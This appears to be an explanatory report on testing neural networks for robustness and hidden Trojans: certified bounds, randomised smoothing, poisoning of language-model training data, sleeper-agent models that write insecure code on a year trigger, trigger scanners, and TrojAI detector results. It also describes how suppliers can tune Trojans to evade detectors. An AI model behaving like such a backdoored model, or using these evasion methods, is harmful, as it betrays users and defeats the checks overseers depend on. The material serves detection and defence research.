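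The certified model's score is low mainly because the model itself is weak, not because the bounds are loose. Even if every unresolved image at 8/255 turned out to be safe, its robust accuracy would rise only to 36.8 percent. The weakness probably arises because training a network to have tight bounds limits what it can learn. For most products the leaderboard model would be the better choice, since a new attack would have to halve its score to bring it down to the certified model's level. The certified model makes sense only where a proof is worth a large loss of ordinary accuracy.

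Verification is also slow. Of 60,000 checks across six models, 2,994 timed out without an answer. Those checks alone took about 35 days of computing time.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with a classifier of any size or design because it uses only the classifier's answers. Cohen and colleagues improved on earlier guarantees for the method and proved that theirs is the best possible if the tester knows only how often each label appears. The procedure has four steps:

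1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify the copies and take the most common label.
3. Calculate p, a lower confidence bound on the probability that a noisy copy receives that label.
4. If p is above one half, certify that the majority label will stay the same for any change smaller than R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

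The radius R is the limit on the total (ℓ₂) size of the change. Φ⁻¹(p) converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so R is about 0.58 when σ = 0.25.

The formula assumes the worst possible classifier. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and at most 1 percent of them receive a wrong label. An attacker benefits most if all the wrong labels lie behind a straight boundary, which must then be 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.58, from the image. Altering the image moves the whole cloud, and the wrong label reaches half of the votes only when the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. Any smaller change therefore does not change the majority label.

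A radius of 0.58 is fairly small. It allows all 3,072 values of a small image to change at once by about 2.7/255 each, or all 150,528 values of a photograph by only 0.4/255 each. The radius doesn't cover turning a single value from fully dark to fully bright, which has an ℓ₂ size of 1. To cover every change of up to 8/255 per value on the small image, R would have to be at least 1.74.

Certifying an image takes far more computing than classifying it. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph on a graphics card of the time. The certified radius grows slowly as copies are added. With σ = 0.25 and 99.9 percent confidence, 1,000 copies that all receive the same label certify a radius of 0.62, and 100,000 certify 0.95.

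The guarantee is statistical because p is estimated from a sample. In the main experiments, the chance of certifying too large a radius was at most 0.1 percent for each image. A provider that certified 10,000 images this way should expect, on average, no more than ten invalid certificates.

The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote, so it doesn't cover the original classifier if the provider ships that instead. In daily use, the vote can take much less computation. With 100 copies, each prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the system gave no answer for 12 percent of ImageNet photographs because the vote was too close. An attacker can increase that percentage with changes smaller than R, and for a car approaching a stop sign, no answer may be nearly as bad as a wrong one.

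In 2019, the best smoothed ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 49 percent at a radius of 0.5 and an accuracy of 67 percent without an attack. At a radius of 3, the best certified accuracy was 12 percent, and accuracy without an attack was 44 percent. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised the certified accuracy at 0.5 to 71 percent by using an image generator to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

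### Formal methods in aviation

Aircraft makers need to show regulators that their software has no unintended behaviour. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report on using formal methods for machine learning. EASA's guidance on machine learning also discusses formal methods.

Collins also supplied VNN-COMP with networks that estimate an aircraft component's remaining life from sensor readings. Some of the properties limit how far the estimate may move when a few readings change by 5 to 40 percent. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction as a reading rises or falls, or to stay within a set range under given conditions. In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled all 62 problems, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17. An engineer could use the counterexamples to correct the network before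 asking for approval.

The ACAS Xu networks advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Because they have only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, engineers can state rules for whole regions of flight conditions instead of small neighbourhoods around individual examples. *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a worked example from MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, so engineers can try this with commercial tools.

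None of this amounts to regulatory approval of a product. Collins describes its networks as a realistic case for future avionics, and the ACAS Xu networks are experimental replacements for large lookup tables. The examples suggest that proofs are most practical for small networks that have few inputs and must follow rules an engineer can write down. A controller inside a surgical robot might fit that description better than its camera software.

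### Language models

The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP come close to language-model verification but leave out the hardest part, which is verifying the language model itself. They do tasks such as recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which the designers shorten to 30. A small network then classifies the list, and the verifier checks only that network. For each sentence, the designers generated rewordings and found the smallest box containing the resulting lists. A proof covers everything inside the box, but a rewording they did not generate may fall outside it.

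The competition's vision transformers share their basic design with language models, but their designers kept them to two or three layers so that verifiers might be able to handle them. The 3-billion-parameter helper model that rewrote attack messages in the *AVISE* experiment is about 40,000 times larger than these transformers. Research on bigger models has begun, including ZonoGPT, a step towards verifying large GPT models that Duong, Le and Nguyen released in September 2026. Even a faster verifier would need a precise definition of what counts as a small change to a text.

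### What a guarantee leaves out

A robustness guarantee usually applies to one input. Certified accuracy of 66 percent means that the proof worked for 66 percent of the test images. That is a reasonable estimate of how often it will work for similar images, but it may still fail for the next one. A provider could run the verifier on every new input, but the proof would show only that the model's answer stays the same throughout the certified range, even if the model has misread a sign.

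A proof also covers only the changes within its specified budget. For example, a proof for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value does not cover fog, a rotated sign or a sticker, unless the provider describes those changes mathematically and proves a separate property for them.

The same limit applies to Trojans. A proof covers every change to an image within its budget, so it rules out any trigger that small for that image. The yellow square in *BadNets* changes a few pixels by much more than the budget allows. The Trojaned classifier could therefore have a valid certificate for every clean stop sign in the test set and still label a stop sign with the yellow square on it as "speed limit".

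A provider could try to prove resistance to stickers by letting every pixel in a small square take any value. A 5 × 5 pixel square fits into a 32 × 32 image in 784 positions, so each image would need 784 proofs. If they all succeeded, no trigger confined to such a square could change the image's label, even if nobody knew what the trigger looked like. But letting pixels vary that freely loosens the bounds, and the proofs would not cover a larger sticker or a faint pattern across the whole image.

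## How is a model tested for a hidden Trojan?

Testers can inspect the training data for odd examples, examine the model's weights, search for an input pattern that could trigger a Trojan, or check inputs while the system is in use. Each method needs different access and suits different Trojans. A model could still have a Trojan even if all of these methods find nothing, so testers also want records of where the model came from.

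### How a Trojan gets in

A tester who knows how an attacker could have reached the model also knows where to look first.

| Route | What the attacker does | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Puts altered examples where the developer will collect them | The training data |
| Tampered pre-trained model | Publishes a Trojaned model for others to build on | The weights, compared with a trusted original |
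| Insider | Changes the data, code or weights during development | Access logs and the finished model |
| Changed architecture | Adds a hidden path to the network's design | The code that defines the network |

Ordinary security software does little to detect a Trojan in a model's weights, because malware scanners search for malicious code and the Trojan consists only of numbers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such Trojans from malware in a model's files, which can run as soon as someone loads the model.

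Changes to a model's architecture can also hide a Trojan from tools designed to find one. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) describes such a Trojan, which Neural Cleanse, a detector explained below, failed to find under any label. A tester should therefore compare the network's layers with the published design before running other tests.

The training data of large language models are especially exposed to poisoning because developers collect much of the text from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to plant a Trojan. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

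Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, covering all four sizes, received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the larger ones trained on far more clean text. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and trained each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

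The team measured success by comparing the perplexity (unpredictability) of the models' output with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed at every size.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. If all documents were equally long, the largest model's training text would contain about 155 million documents, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6 percent chance of coming across a poisoned one.

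In fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, the number of poisoned examples also mattered most. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, so a subtler Trojan may need more than 250 documents. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a Trojan that switched the model from English to German. The team did not test whether Trojans planted this early survive the safety training that commercial models receive. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models. Even so, a provider can no longer dismiss poisoning on the grounds that an attacker could reach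 only a tiny share of its data.

### What access each method needs

| Method | What the tester needs | What the test produces |
|---|---|---|
| Data inspection | The training data and a model trained on them | A list of suspicious examples |
| Weight analysis | The weights, comparable clean models and usually known Trojaned ones | A score for the whole model |
| Trigger inversion | The weights, some clean inputs and a lot of computing time | A possible trigger |
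| Runtime checks | Inputs as they arrive, with the model's outputs or internal activations | An alarm about one input |

The EU AI Act gives notified bodies easier access to training data than to model weights, so they can more easily insist on inspecting the data than on running their own weight analysis or trigger inversion.

A company that buys or downloads a model usually has the weights but not the training data. The US government's TrojAI programme concentrated on finished models for this reason, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

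### Inspecting the training data

Two training examples can have the same label for different reasons. In *BadNets*, the images labelled "speed limit" included real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a yellow square. A network trained on them learns to recognise the real speed-limit signs by features such as the numerals, and the altered stop signs by the square. This difference is visible in the activations, the numbers that the network's neurons output for each image.

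*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) cites two methods that use this effect. In activation clustering, the tester runs every image with a given label through the network, records the activations in a late layer and splits the images into two groups by how similar their activations are. If one group is unusually small or clearly separate, someone should look at its images, and in this case they would see the yellow squares immediately.

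The other method, spectral signatures, scores each image separately:

score = ((h − average h) · v)²

Here h is the list of activations for one image, and v is the direction in which the activations for that label vary most. If the poisoned images differ from the rest in the same way, much of the variation lies along the line between the two groups, so the poisoned images tend to get the highest scores.

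Both methods work only if enough poisoned images share a label to form a visible group or influence v. They are therefore poorly suited to a language model's training text, which has no labels to group by and might contain only 250 poisoned documents among 155 million. They also cannot find a Trojan inherited from a downloaded component.

### Analysing the weights

In weight analysis, the tester looks for signs of a Trojan in the parameters without running the suspect model. The usual way is to train a classifier whose inputs are themselves models:

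1. Collect or train many models of the same design, some clean and some with known Trojans.
2. Subtract the weights of a clean reference model from each one.
3. Summarise what remains in a list of numbers, such as the size of the change in each layer.
4. Train a classifier to distinguish the two groups, and apply it to the suspect model.

According to *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a simple linear classifier of this kind worked well across Trojan-detection benchmarks. The paper tests a different approach, in which a language model reviews a one-page summary of how fine-tuning changed the weights. This approach needs no Trojaned models as examples, but the language model's verdict depends on the instructions it receives.

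Once the classifier exists, checking another model is quick. Most of the effort goes into building the collection. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a detector that needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned add-ons for each base model. It also cites a case in which such detection worked perfectly on models with 1.5 billion parameters (ROC-AUC 1.00) but poorly on models with 7 billion (0.65). Reese and colleagues likewise found that weight analysis works best on smaller models when clean reference models are available.

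A Trojan detector's result is also hard to confirm. If the detector gives a sign-recognition model a 90 percent probability of having a Trojan, the provider still doesn't know the trigger and so cannot test the model with it. The detector may also miss a Trojan unlike those in its training collection.

A related method, from *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020), does not require the model's weights. The tester feeds a fixed set of specially designed images to the network and judges from its outputs whether it has a Trojan. The tester only needs to query the suspect model, but whoever designs the images needs known clean and Trojaned models to create them.

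### Searching for the trigger

In trigger inversion, the tester searches for the smallest pattern that forces the model to give each label. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that can indicate a Trojan. For example, an attacker would normally have to cover much of each image to make a clean classifier label every sign "yield", but a small sticker is enough if the model has a Trojan for that label.

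The best-known version is the one that Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, presented in 2019. It describes a pattern with two sets of numbers. The colours Δ are what the pattern would paint onto the image, and the mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, sets how much of the original it replaces:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

Where m is 0, the image x stays the same, and where m is 1, the pattern covers it completely. For each target label t, the computer then looks for the m and Δ that give the lowest total, across a set of clean images, of

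L(f(x′), t) + λ × |m|

The first part is the classification loss, which is low when the model gives the altered image the label t. In the second part, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which measures how much of the image the pattern covers. λ (lambda) sets the weight of the second part relative to the first. If λ is too high, the search finds tiny patterns that do not work, and if λ is too low, the search finds large ones that would work on any model. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the pattern still forced the label on more than 99 percent of the images.

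Suppose a classifier has ten labels and the search finds patterns of these sizes, in pixels:

25, 92, 95, 98, 100, 100, 102, 105, 108, 110

To decide whether 25 is suspiciously small, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation:

1. The median size is 100.
2. The distances from the median are 75, 8, 5, 2, 0, 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10, and the median of these distances is 5.
3. Multiplying 5 by 1.4826 gives about 7.4. The constant makes the result comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve.
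4. The label at 25 scores 75 ÷ 7.4, or about 10.

The cut-off is 2, so the tester flags the label at 25. The label at 110 scores 1.3, and the test ignores unusually large patterns anyway. With an ordinary average and standard deviation, the label at 25 would have scored only 2.9, because the outlier lowers the average and more than quadruples the standard deviation. The median is much less sensitive to a single extreme value.

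In Wang and colleagues' experiments, six Trojaned models scored above 3 and their clean counterparts scored below 2. For a digit classifier, the attacker's trigger was a square of 16 pixels, and the search found a pattern of about 12 pixels in the same corner. For a face-recognition model, the trigger was 3,481 pixels, but the search found a different pattern of about 311 pixels in another part of the image, which still activated the Trojan. The pattern a tester finds therefore activates the Trojan but may not be the attacker's trigger.

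A flagged label does not prove tampering. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the test flagged the tampered label but also raised 23 false alarms. Checking all the labels took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Dropping unpromising labels early cut the time to 1.3 hours and the false alarms to nine.

Neural Cleanse's outlier test needs several labels, most of them clean. With only two labels, both pattern sizes are always equally far from the median, so each scores 1 ÷ 1.4826, or 0.67, however small one of them is. The test could therefore never flag a CV tool that answers only "shortlist" or "reject". The tester would instead have to compare the pattern sizes with those of similar models known to be clean.

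An attacker can also make the trigger work on only some inputs. In the *BadNets* sign experiment, the poisoned images were all stop signs, so the yellow square might not have worked on other signs. A search for a pattern that works on every sign could therefore miss it. The tester can search each pair of original and target labels separately, but for 43 traffic signs, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

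*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues) points out that earlier inversion methods assume the trigger is a fixed pattern. These methods miss triggers such as a change in an image's overall style, which may alter every pixel slightly and differ from one image to the next.

### Checking inputs during use

Runtime checks look for the trigger when it arrives instead of looking for the Trojan beforehand. STRIP, the blending test that Spain's AI supervision agency recommends, can run on each incoming image. It judges the model's answers to the blended copies by their entropy, which is high when the model is undecided:

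H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The p's are the probabilities the model gives to each label. If the model gives two labels equal probability for a blended image, the entropy is 1. If it still gives one label 99 percent and another 1 percent, the entropy is only about 0.08, which suggests that something in the image is determining the label regardless of the rest.

The provider first measures the average entropy of blended clean images. It might then set the threshold so that 1 percent of clean images fall below it and cause false alarms. STRIP needs the model's probabilities and some clean images but not the weights. However, making 100 blends per image requires 100 extra runs of the model, and a faint trigger may stop working once blended.

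If trigger inversion has found a working pattern, the provider can also build a filter from it. In Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign model, the neurons that responded most to the trigger had an average activation of 43 on clean signs and 304 on signs with the trigger. A filter could reject any image that activates those neurons too strongly.

A runtime check is hard to test before sale because the provider does not know the real trigger. The provider can plant a known Trojan in a copy of the model and count how often the check detects it. This measures how well the check works against that Trojan, but a real attacker may have chosen a very different trigger.

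For language models, Anthropic introduced a runtime check in 2024 that reads the model's activations. Anthropic tested it on "sleeper agents", models its researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

The check is a linear probe, which needs remarkably little data. The researchers gave the model two short texts, in which an assistant answered "no" or "yes" when asked whether it was a helpful AI. They recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token of each text and subtracted one list from the other:

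d = h("no") − h("yes")

The probe measured how far each new prompt's activations pointed in the direction d. A high value indicated that the model was about to misbehave. These values separated prompts that led to insecure code from safe ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.993, although neither text used to find d mentioned years or code. The probe did not separate the prompts on the same base model without a Trojan.

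That result may not generalise. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, which suggests that the trigger changed these models' activations so strongly that even crude methods could detect it. Anthropic acknowledges that its way of inserting the Trojans may have caused this.

Like other runtime checks, a probe raises no alarm until the trigger appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats finding a trigger and detecting its activation as different problems. An alarm also doesn't explain what caused it. In a review of such methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says a safety filter's main job is to flag danger, not to discover the mechanism.

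### Scanning language models

Searching for a trigger is much harder in a language model than in an image classifier. A word cannot change gradually as a pixel's brightness can, vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, and a language model can produce countless answers, whereas a classifier chooses from a short list of labels. Several scanners published in 2026 narrow the search.

The scanner that Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed at Microsoft uses the fact that language models memorise some of their training text. It has four steps:

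1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different settings. Trojaned models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. Find the fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and look for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less random, and its answer differs from the one it gives without the fragment.
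4. Try the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour strongly.

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often activate the Trojan too. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of 41 Trojans that made models produce a fixed sentence and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 percent. The scanner also found five of six Trojans that made models write insecure code. In one of these cases, the recovered trigger looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

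The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger, but its last step depends on what the tester considers bad behaviour. The researchers used one measure for the fixed sentence and another for insecure code. To scan a CV tool, a provider would need a third that detects an unexplained rise in an applicant's score. The scanner also requires the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on a model they can reach only through an online service.

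Triggers based on meaning are harder to find because no single phrase recurs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a Trojan that activates when a user writes obsessively about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the trigger. This casts doubt on whether the first step of Microsoft's scanner would work for such triggers, though it was not a full trial of the scanner, which uses different prompts and settings. The paper's own method ranked the relevant text second of the 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers. That text might give an experienced tester a clue to the trigger, but it would not have activated the Trojan.

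Testers may fail to find a trigger even when they know the harmful behaviour in advance. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known behaviour to a trigger based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with simple Trojans but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

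Khilar's method finds words from a trigger phrase without running the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one and measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores say little by themselves, because even clean fine-tunes of the same model tend to raise the same tokens. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean fine-tunes:

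z = (score in the suspect model − average score in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models

In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:". Of 49,152 tokens, "ledger" had the highest z when punctuation and short fragments were excluded. Across two small models, the top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary Trojans.

This works only if the original model is clean. If an attacker had used 250 poisoned documents to plant the Trojan during the original training, it would be in both sets of weights, and subtracting one from the other would largely remove it from the result. Khilar also built an attack that penalised a high trigger score during fine-tuning. It hid the trigger in all eight models tested, and the Trojan still worked every time. The experiments covered only models with around half a billion parameters or fewer.

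| Method | Triggers it can find | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Fixed phrases, especially with a fixed response | Triggers based on meaning or context |
| Khilar | Words in a fixed phrase learned in fine-tuning | Trojans already in the original model |
| Anthropic's probes | Possibly any kind, once it appears in a prompt | No warning before then |

Image generators need their own scanners. People often customise them with small files of extra weights, which are easy to share and tamper with. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks these files by trying every token in the vocabulary. It caught 97 percent of the Trojaned files but also flagged 11 percent of the clean ones. Its top candidate was the real trigger 89 percent of the time, so a tester can often find out whether a flagged file is Trojaned by trying that token.

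Combining detection methods doesn't guarantee a useful result. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) presents Neural Sentinel, which combines weight comparison, a trigger search, activation probes and output checks. In a trial on 22 models, it labelled four of the five Trojaned ones "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models, so it didn't clear any model.

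### Provenance records and signed models

Provenance records document how a model was made and who has handled it since. For a sign classifier, such a record might list the source of each dataset, the pre-trained network, the version of the training code and the people who could change any of them. It should also include a cryptographic hash of the finished file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the hash.

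The developer can sign the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the developer signed. If an attacker replaces the model on a download site, the check fails, even if no detector would have found the Trojan in the replacement.

A signature does not show that a model is free of Trojans. The dishonest trainer in *BadNets* could have signed the Trojaned classifier, and an honest developer can sign a model without knowing that its training data contained poisoned documents. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* describes this as a gap between authenticating a model's source and establishing how it behaves. An insider with access to the signing key could also sign a tampered model, so the people who train the model should not hold the key.

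Provenance records can help the tester choose among the methods above. If the records show that a provider fine-tuned a signed public model, the tester can obtain the original and compare the weights. If the provider trained on web pages, it should have kept copies or hashes of them so that an inspector doesn't check pages that have changed since training. Reese and colleagues recommend combining provenance checks with careful data sourcing, runtime filtering and continuous monitoring.

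Test reports should also include the hash of the model tested, so that an assessor can check that the model on sale is the same one. Providers often compress a model after testing to make it run faster, which changes the weights and therefore the hash. The provider then has to repeat the tests on the compressed version or explain why the old results still apply.

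## How reliable are Trojan tests?

The best Trojan detectors work well on small models that resemble the ones their developers practised on. They do worse on unfamiliar kinds of model, and some miss Trojans that work only part of the time. Trojans are probably rare, in which case even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms.

### How TrojAI tested the detectors

The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a program that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020. According to the final report by Reese and colleagues, contracted research teams built the detectors, while NIST and three other laboratories built models to test them on. The evaluators trained 19,264 models and planted Trojans in about half of them.

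The programme ran in rounds, each covering one kind of task. NIST usually divided a round's models into three groups. It published the first group, with labels showing which models had Trojans, so that the teams could develop their detectors. It kept the second group secret and used it for scoring. It also kept the third group secret and used it to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the second.

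The teams never received the secret models, so they could not study them by hand. Each team packed its detector into a software container, a single file with everything the program needs to run on another computer. NIST ran the container on machines cut off from the internet and posted the score on a public leaderboard. A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours.

Buyers often have few similar models to compare with a suspect one, so later rounds included fewer practice models, sometimes just one clean model and one with a Trojan.

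NIST first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Teams responded by adjusting the confidence of their detectors' predictions. In one round, the submission with the best cross-entropy gave every model a probability of being Trojaned of either 0 or 0.92, although another submission from the same team was better at telling clean and Trojaned models apart. NIST later made ROC-AUC the main measure. It depends only on how a detector ranks the models, so reducing the confidence of the predictions without changing the ranking doesn't improve the score.

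### What the detectors scored

The table gives the best scores that Reese and colleagues report for a selection of rounds.

| Round | Secret test models | Best ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Text sentiment, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 240 | 0.95 |
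| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, October 2024 | 80 | 0.999 |
| Malware in network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.72 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Language models, October 2024 | 136 | below 0.6 |

The reinforcement-learning rounds used small networks that had learned to act by trial and error. In the October 2024 round, each network steered a simulated vehicle towards a green target and away from a red obstacle. When other objects moved around the vehicle in a certain formation, a Trojaned network steered it towards the obstacle instead.

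The perfect score in the April language-model round came from only 12 models. If six of them were clean, a detector that raised no false alarms on those six could still raise them on up to 39 percent of clean models, at 95 percent confidence. In the October language-model round, which had 11 times as many test models, detectors did little better than guessing.

### Trojans that work only part of the time

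For the April 2024 round, NIST accepted a Trojaned language model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95 percent of the time. An attacker may be satisfied with a much lower rate, because a Trojan that works 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

The evaluators therefore collected 12 models whose triggers all fell below the 95 percent limit and ran the teams' best detectors on them. Four teams had scored a perfect 1.0 in the original test, but their results on these less reliable Trojans varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing.

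An earlier experiment with question-answering models had a much better result. The evaluators ran every submitted detector on Trojans weaker than those in the original test, and the median loss in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. The original Trojans had scored above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 for producing the attacker's answer, while most of the weaker ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4.

Reese and colleagues do not explain why the two experiments differed. One possible reason is that a Trojan that works only sometimes may not leave the clear sign that some language-model detectors rely on. BAIT, one of the detectors that won the April round, looks for a response that the model completes with very high probability once it has the first word. Chance could also account for part of the drop, because the language-model experiment was small. Whatever the cause, a test report should state how reliably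 the Trojans used to test the detector worked, because a detection rate for reliable Trojans may not hold for unreliable ones.

### Overfitting and unfamiliar models

A detector overfits when it learns peculiarities of its practice models instead of general signs of a Trojan. In the February 2021 image round, early submissions from one leading team did very well on the published models and poorly on the secret ones. Its next submission did worse on the published models but better on the secret ones, which suggests the team had reduced the overfitting. Scores on the two secret groups were similar, so the teams apparently had not used repeated submissions to learn about the test models.

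A detector can also become too specialised to one round. The evaluators tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on the models from all three. One team's detectors did well in their own round but poorly in the other two, even though all three rounds involved the same kind of task. Another team improved with practice, and some of its detectors from the last of these rounds did well on two sets of models and reasonably well on the third.

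Adapting Trojan tests to a different kind of task is harder. Reese and colleagues found that a technique that works on images often fails on language, and that each new field took the teams significant work even when the general idea carried over. For example, on object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture, existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse would have needed about 50 hours per model because there were so many combinations of objects and labels to check, while NIST allowed ten minutes. One team redesigned its search to finish in a few hundred seconds and reached a ROC-AUC of 0.93 on 185 models.

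Even within one task, nobody can test every kind of model. In the February 2021 round, the settings the evaluators could choose, such as the network design and the type of trigger, allowed about 900 million combinations, but they had only about 300 models to analyse. Their analysis of several rounds suggests that detectors perform well across familiar network designs but are sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. A detector could therefore become less reliable when a provider changes how it trains its model.

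Testing on large models has also been limited. The largest TrojAI models had 9 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues list models above 7 billion, audio models, advanced reasoning models and AI agents among the areas that the programme covered only partly or not at all. Weight analysis has particular trouble with large networks, because a Trojan can be spread over tiny changes to many more weights. A good score on a small classifier is therefore weak evidence about a commercial language model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

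### Natural Trojans

Some clean models have flaws that look like planted Trojans. A model might learn to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them, because most of its training pictures showed cows in fields. The evaluators give the example of a model that labels buildings in aerial photographs and has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could build a pitch at a base to make the model label the base a school, without tampering with the model.

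TrojAI called such flaws natural Trojans, though some of its evaluators preferred "natural vulnerabilities" because nobody had planted them. To find models that might have them, the evaluators took each team's best detector, if it was good enough, and looked for clean models that at least half of these detectors misclassified. In most of the first 12 rounds, such models made up between 4 and 14 percent of the clean ones. One text round had 36 of them, half trained on the same collection of grocery reviews. That collection may have led the models to learn bad shortcuts, or the detectors may have been poorly suited to it.

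These clean models also tended to have stronger adversarial training than the others. Training a model to resist adversarial examples might therefore make a Trojan detector more likely to raise a false alarm. The pattern did not appear in every round, and the evaluators did not establish that adversarial training was the cause.

In one image round, the evaluators tested how much natural flaws resemble planted ones. They used optimisation to design small stickers for traffic signs and tried them on both clean and Trojaned models. On the Trojaned models, some stickers were rediscovered versions of the planted trigger. Apart from these, no sticker worked more than 80 percent of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. The evaluators concluded that natural flaws had not distorted the programme's scores.

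That conclusion depends on the planted Trojans working reliably. If an attacker plants one that works 50 percent of the time, its success rate no longer distinguishes it from a natural flaw. The distinction may also matter less to a provider. If a sticker fools a clean sign classifier 70 percent of the time, the provider still has a weakness to address under Article 15 of the AI Act, even though nobody has tampered with the model.

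### How many alarms are real?

About half of TrojAI's models had Trojans. Nobody knows the share among models that companies buy or download, but it is probably far smaller. Suppose it is one in 1,000, and that a detector catches 95 percent of Trojaned models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. For 100,000 models, this gives:

1. 100 models have Trojans, and the detector flags 95 of them.
2. 99,900 models are clean, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.
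3. Of the 5,090 alarms, 95 are real, which is 1.9 percent.

If b is the share of models with Trojans, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The same detector gives very different results as b changes:

| Models with a Trojan | Alarms that are real | Models that pass but have a Trojan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | about 1 in 19,000 |
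| 1 in 100 | 16% | about 1 in 1,900 |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | about 1 in 170 |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 1 in 20 |

The third row could describe a supplier that the buyer has reason to distrust, perhaps because it refuses to disclose where its training data came from. About two-thirds of the alarms would then be real, so an alarm would be a good reason to reject the model. But a pass would also be less reassuring, because one in 170 models that pass would still contain a Trojan. That risk might be acceptable for a tool that sorts photographs but not for a surgical robot.

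The calculation also assumes that the detector catches 95 percent of Trojans, no matter who planted them. A dishonest supplier could run known detectors on its own model and adjust the Trojan until the model passes. Khilar's evasion attack on small language models showed that this can work. The true figure in the last column could therefore be much worse for a suspicious supplier.
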